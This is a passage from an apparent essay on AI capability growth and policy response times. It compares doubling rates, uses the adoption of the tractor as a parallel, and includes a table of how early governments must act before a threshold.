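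The small effects are good evidence against the claim that capability turns into social change almost at once, but they don't help much in predicting what happens after a threshold, because anyone who expects a sudden change also expects little to happen before it. Firms that see no reason to reorganise around an AI with a two-hour horizon may see one when the horizon reaches two months. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Both groups forecast modest changes, and their experience is mostly with weaker models.

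AI adoption could still take decades, as the tractor's did. Farmers already owned horses, had to buy the new machine, and in many cases enlarged or rearranged their farms to make the purchase pay. AI users don't each need to buy expensive equipment, so firms can start faster, as Anthropic did with its new-hire questions. But reorganising a hospital or a bank around AI could be slow, as rearranging a farm was.

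### Time to adapt

Altman's expectation that rapid progress will feel "manageable" has some logic, because with a constant doubling time, each year brings the same percentage change as the last, and people can learn what to expect. A company that replaces its AI tools every six months can keep doing so, and a safety team whose budget grows in proportion to AI revenue can keep pace.

But many responses take the same time whatever the doubling time. A law may need two years of drafting and debate, a power station may take longer than that, and a degree may take four years. The next table shows how close to a threshold a quantity can get before a response of a given length has to begin.

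| Time needed to respond | 12-month doubling | 7-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% of the threshold | 30% | 10% |
| 2 years | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| 3 years | 12.5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 4 years | 6% | 0.9% | 0.01% |

If a quantity doubles every 12 months, a government that needs two years to respond can wait until it is a quarter of the way to the threshold. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the government has to act at 1% of the threshold, when the problem still looks remote and the evidence is thin. For a time horizon of one working year, 1% is 20 hours, which the best public models have already passed. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the same government could wait about another year and a half.

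This reply is stronger than the case for easy adaptation, but it is more convincing for some changes than for others. Job losses across the economy require millions of decisions by employers, and according to Census Bureau figures, those decisions have come far more slowly than time horizons have grown. Retraining programmes and employment law may therefore have years to respond, although someone who begins a four-year degree now has to guess what employers will want in 2030.

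Slow adoption offers no such protection when a single user can cause the harm, as in Fox's example of a malicious actor who uses AI to create a pathogen. The time to respond then starts at the first warning and ends when a capable model becomes available, rather than when most firms use one. A government could gain time by writing rules in advance that take effect when models reach a stated level. At a 3.6-month doubling time, cutting the response time from three years to one would let the government wait until models were at 10% of the threshold instead of 0.1%.
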